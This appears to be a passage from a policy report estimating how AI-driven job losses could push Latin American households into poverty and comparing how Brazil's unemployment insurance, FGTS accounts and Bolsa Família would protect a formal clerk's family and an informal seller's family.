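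Egana-delSol and Bravo-Ortega (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Transformations in Latin America*, also find that effects vary by wage level. They associate AI with job growth among the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of workers. Average pay in the top fifth falls because some people from the middle move into its lower end. Those people gain, but the results could also mean that others from the middle end up at the bottom. Ciaschi and colleagues' simulation includes no upward moves.

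The World Bank has the tools for a fuller estimate. In *Considering Labor Informality in Forecasting Poverty and Inequality*, Montoya Muñoz, Olivieri and Braga built a microsimulation for Latin America and the Caribbean that traces the effects of a macroeconomic forecast on individual households through several channels, including informal work. Their model isn't about AI, but researchers could feed it a forecast in which AI displaces clerks, lowers informal pay and raises output. Judging by their titles, none of the 19 background papers listed for the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 does this.

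### A rough count in people

World Bank data allow another order-of-magnitude estimate. Non-poor households whose head loses a job are about 22 percentage points more likely to become poor than those whose head keeps one. If AI took the jobs of 10% of the heads of non-poor households, about 2.2% of those households would become poor. Roughly three quarters of the region's 600 million or so people are not poor, so this would push about 1.6% of the population, or ten million people, into poverty.

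| Heads of non-poor households who lose their jobs | Non-poor households that become poor | Rise in the poverty rate | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 2 million |
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.8 points | 5 million |
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.6 points | 10 million |

The first two rows match the earlier estimate that generative AI could fully automate 2 to 5% of the region's jobs. They assume that all of these jobs disappear and that household heads lose them at the same rate as other workers. Women and young people hold more of the jobs most open to automation, and many of them are not household heads, so fewer heads could be affected. But the calculation leaves out every family that loses a second wage.

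The 22 points are an average from 2021 to 2023, when Latin American economies were recovering from the pandemic and other employers were hiring. If many firms cut the same kind of job at once, a displaced clerk would have more trouble finding work, and the risk for each family would be higher. The figure is also only a one-year correlation. The calculation leaves out losses to people whose own jobs AI doesn't affect.

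## What protects a household that loses earnings?

Whether a family becomes poor after an earner loses a job depends partly on what replaces the wage. Latin American governments run two main kinds of protection. Formal workers can claim severance pay, savings in an individual account or, in some countries, unemployment insurance, and very poor families can get cash transfers. Many vulnerable households get neither, because their earners work informally and their income is too high for a transfer.

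### Insurance for formal workers

Severance pay is a lump sum that an employer owes to a worker it dismisses. In Mexico, an employer that dismisses someone without good reason owes three months' wages. Workers often lose this money when their employer goes bankrupt. An insurance company that replaces its clerks with software is probably still solvent, so severance may protect workers better from AI layoffs than from layoffs in a recession.

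With an individual account, the employer pays in a share of the wage every month, and the worker withdraws the balance after dismissal. Someone who has held the job for only a few months has very little to withdraw.

Unemployment insurance pays a monthly benefit from a common fund for a limited time. Only about a third of the region's countries have a national scheme of income support for the unemployed, according to *Employment in Crisis*, a World Bank book. Development Pathways, a consultancy, cites a 2019 count of nine countries with unemployment insurance, including Argentina, Brazil, the Bahamas and Barbados. Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Uruguay also have schemes. Only about 12% of the region's unemployed have received benefits, and coverage is low even in Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. *Employment in Crisis* attributes this mainly to informal work.

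All three forms of protection require a dismissal, so a clerk who keeps his job on lower pay can't claim anything. Neither can a school leaver who never gets an office job, although reduced hiring accounts for most of AI's measured effect on young workers in the US.

### Transfers for the poor

Brazil's Bolsa Família paid 19.07 million families an average of R$784 (Brazilian reais) in November 2026, according to Aqui Acontece's *Bolsa Família chega a mais de 19 milhões de famílias*. About 49 million people live in these families. To join, a family's income must be at most R$218 per person per month, according to a Brazilian government leaflet.

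That limit is far below the World Bank's poverty line of $8.30 a day per person, which is very roughly R$800 a month in Brazil after adjusting for price differences and inflation. A family with a monthly income of R$400 per person is therefore poor by the Bank's measure but has nearly twice the income Bolsa Família allows.

The gap may be growing. In October 2026 the government raised the payments by 15% to make up for inflation since March 2023 (NovoEste, *Bolsa Família é reajustado em 15%; medida vale a partir de outubro*, 2026). The income limit appears to have stayed at R$218. If so, inflation has cut its value by about 13%, and some families have become ineligible only because their pay kept up with prices.

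### The same loss in two Brazilian families

Two hypothetical couples each have one school-age child. In each family the main earner makes R$2,500 a month and the partner makes R$800 from part-time cleaning, so the family has R$1,100 per person. One main earner is a clerk who has had a formal job for exactly two years, and the other is an informal street seller. The clerk's employer then dismisses him, and the seller loses her pitch and all her earnings.

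The clerk can claim unemployment insurance if the employer had no just cause for dismissing him. The payment depends on his average recent pay. Brazil uses this formula, with the 2026 amounts rounded:

- up to R$2,222 of average pay: 80% of it, but at least the minimum wage of R$1,621
- from R$2,222 to R$3,704: R$1,778 plus half of the amount above R$2,222
- above R$3,704: a flat R$2,519

The minimum and maximum come from the labour ministry's 2026 table, published by the legal information service Diário das Leis (2026). The lower threshold follows from the maximum and the percentages in Diário das Leis' 2022 table. The clerk would get R$1,778 + 0.5 × (R$2,500 − R$2,222) = R$1,917 a month.

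Brazil's unemployment insurance lasts three to five months depending on time in work, according to Diário das Leis' *Tabela do seguro desemprego 2021*. A worker with two years in the job is entitled to five months. Workers must apply between the 7th and the 120th day after dismissal.

He also has an individual FGTS account. His employer paid 8% of his wage into it each month, so after two years it holds about R$4,800 before interest. Because the employer dismissed him without cause, it must add a 40% penalty of R$1,920, which brings the lump sum to R$6,720.

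The seller can't claim any of this. The Brazilian government says its unemployment insurance covers formal employees, domestic workers, small-scale fishers and people rescued from forced labour. Her family can't join Bolsa Família either, because her partner's R$800 leaves them with R$267 per person, R$49 over the limit.

| | Clerk's family | Seller's family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per person before the loss | R$1,100 | R$1,100 |
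| Income per person while insurance lasts (five months) | R$906 | R$267 |
| Income per person afterwards, if nobody finds work | R$267 | R$267 |
| Lump sum | R$6,720 | None |

The clerk's family stays above the poverty line for five months, while the seller's family falls below it immediately. If the clerk's family saved the whole lump sum during that time, it could stay at about the line for another four months.

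The result depends heavily on the partner's income. If the partner earned R$600 instead of R$800, the seller's family would have R$200 per person and would qualify for Bolsa Família. It would get the minimum of R$691 plus R$58 for the child, which would raise its income to R$1,349, R$549 more than if the partner earned R$800. That is still only R$450 per person, a little over half of the poverty line.

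### Do the payments work?

Brazilian studies suggest that unemployment insurance harms formal employment less than economists once feared. Gerard and Gonzaga (2021), in *Informal Labor and the Efficiency Cost of Social Programs*, found that workers who could claim for longer returned to formal jobs more slowly. But the cost of this effect was lower than in the US, and lower still in the parts of Brazil with more informal work, because most of the extra money there went to people who would not have found a formal job quickly anyway.

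The timing of payments also matters. In *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing* (2021), Gerard and Naritomi used spending records to show that Brazilians who received severance pay spent 35% more at the time of the layoff, but later spent 14% less than before it. The clerk's family is therefore unlikely to save its R$6,720 for the sixth month. Paying the same money in monthly instalments would probably protect the family for longer.

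The best evidence on informal workers comes from the 2020 pandemic. Several countries first tried to extend unemployment insurance. According to Development Pathways, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay loosened their rules, while Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay raised benefits. The measures lasted from two months in Mexico City to six in Argentina. Except in Uruguay, they mostly reached no more than 6% of the labour force.

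Brazil also created an emergency payment of R$600 a month for adults without formal jobs, and twice that for single mothers. Families qualified if their income was at most half the minimum wage per person, about three times Bolsa Família's limit at the time. About 68 million people received the payment. Brazil's statistics office estimated that the share of Brazilians living on less than $5.50 a day fell from about 26% in 2019 to about 24% in 2020, and that it would have been about 32% in 2020 without social programmes. The share rose to about 29% in 2021, after the government had cut the payments.

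The 32% figure comes from removing the transfers and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the payments, some people would have gone out to work despite the virus, and shops would have had fewer customers, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The payments were unusually generous, but they show that a government can reach families that neither insurance nor ordinary transfers cover. The seller's family would qualify under an income limit of half the current minimum wage, about R$810 per person.

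### How fast can a newly poor family get help?

A family that has left Bolsa Família can return to the programme more quickly than a family that has never been poor can join it. According to the Brazilian government, the local authority can restore the family's benefit directly if its income falls to R$218 per person or less and its record is up to date. Families already in the programme can keep half their benefit for a time if their earnings rise. In November 2026, 2.06 million families were doing so and received an average of R$427.

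Getting a benefit back can be hard in practice. Brasil de Fato (2025) reports that a woman in Brasília who lived alone lost her benefit when sick pay took her over the income limit.

New applicants to Brazil's Bolsa Família first have to register with their local authority. The government's *Calendário Operacional do Programa Bolsa Família (PBF) 2026* shows that changes to the register reach the payment system only once a month. A family that registers just after the cut-off has to wait for the following month's payroll.

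Budget limits can cause a much longer delay. Madeiro (2025), in *Bolsa Família Faces Limited Budget, Leaves 750,000 People on Waiting List*, reported that Bolsa Família had reached its spending limit in October 2025. Priority goes to groups such as indigenous families, waste pickers and homeless people. A family that was middle class a year earlier would usually wait behind them, even if its income had fallen to zero.

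Fraud checks also delay aid. In Brazil, registrations of people living alone rose sharply in 2022, an election year, and Congress later required home visits before such people could join. A court settlement has suspended that rule until July 2027, according to O Popular. In 2020, by contrast, Brazil let people apply through a phone app. The first payments went out about a week after the aid law took effect, but some went to people who did not qualify.

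### Who would pay?

Unemployment insurance for clerks would be fairly cheap. If a million Brazilian clerks lost their jobs to AI and each received five payments of R$1,917, the total would be about R$9.6 billion, less than the R$14.9 billion that Bolsa Família spent in November 2026 alone. The five million extra payments would add about 15% to the 34 million that the government expects to make each year. Losing a million jobs would still be a large shock to the labour market, since Brazil added only 1.4 million formal jobs in 2025, according to the government.

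Protecting informal workers who lose income when displaced clerks enter their trades would cost much more, because there are more of these workers and their losses are harder to identify. The 2020 emergency payments cost about 4% of GDP. The finance minister expects Bolsa Família to cost 1.2 to 1.25% of GDP in 2027, down from about 1.5% around the start of 2023. *Governo prevê Bolsa Família sem reajuste em 2027* (Moraes, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that the government's budget proposal reduced the programme's funds and kept the 2023 payment amounts. The 15% increase came less than three weeks later, so spending on transfers can change quickly with political priorities.

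AI could also reduce the money available for insurance. Contributions usually come from formal wages, so if formal jobs disappear, contributions fall just as claims rise. The problem is smaller for Brazil's unemployment insurance, which relies mainly on a tax on companies' revenue, than for the country's individual accounts, which depend entirely on wages.

Raising contributions could make the problem worse. The minimum wage plus contributions for pensions, health and unemployment insurance averages 36% of output per worker in Latin America, compared with 22% in OECD countries, according to estimates by Ripani and colleagues that the OECD cites. Many small firms already avoid these costs by hiring informally. Higher contributions would give them another reason to do so and make software cheaper relative to a registered clerk.

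### What the World Bank, the ILO and the unions propose

In their joint study of the region, the World Bank and the ILO recommend stronger social protection during job changes, lifelong learning, better digital access and help for informal workers to move into formal jobs. They say social protection should focus particularly on women, who hold more of the jobs that AI could automate. In 2025 the World Bank also recommended stronger job protection, and more frequent labour market data so that governments can detect job losses early.

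Income support has the best evidence behind it, although the two organisations don't specify a scheme. The Brazilian studies support monthly payments for formal workers who lose their jobs, and evidence from the 2020 payments supports a higher income limit for everyone else.

The evidence that training protects households that lose earnings is weaker. In a randomised trial in Colombia by Attanasio, Kugler and Meghir, training raised the earnings of poor young women by about a fifth. These women were at the start of their working lives, so the result may not carry over to a 45-year-old clerk whose occupation is shrinking.

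Stricter job protection could leave more people without work, as strong enforcement of labour law seems to have done after Brazil's tariff cuts. Governments could use better data to decide when to start emergency payments, as long as the data include informal workers.

The unions want protections that apply before a layoff. On 1 October 2026, TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, called for a regional action plan on AI and decent work. Its members in the region want governments to require collective bargaining before employers introduce AI, and to ban the use of AI against unions. The OECD and the unions would jointly review each country's progress, using indicators such as jobs lost and created. TUAC argues that AI threatens the formal jobs governments are trying to create, so job losses could increase informality.

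Unions could persuade firms through bargaining to retrain clerks or move them to other work instead of dismissing them, but there is little evidence yet on whether this happens in Latin America. Few employees in the region belong to a union, and street sellers have no employer to bargain with.

The IDB proposes making it easier for the self-employed to join social security and linking contributory schemes with those that don't require contributions. The proposal isn't specific to AI, but it comes closest to protecting the seller's family. Easier enrolment would not be enough by itself, since Brazil's simplified scheme for the self-employed provides a pension and sick pay but no unemployment benefit. Insuring their earnings would be harder, because officials can check whether an employer has dismissed a clerk but can't easily check whether a seller has lost half her customers.
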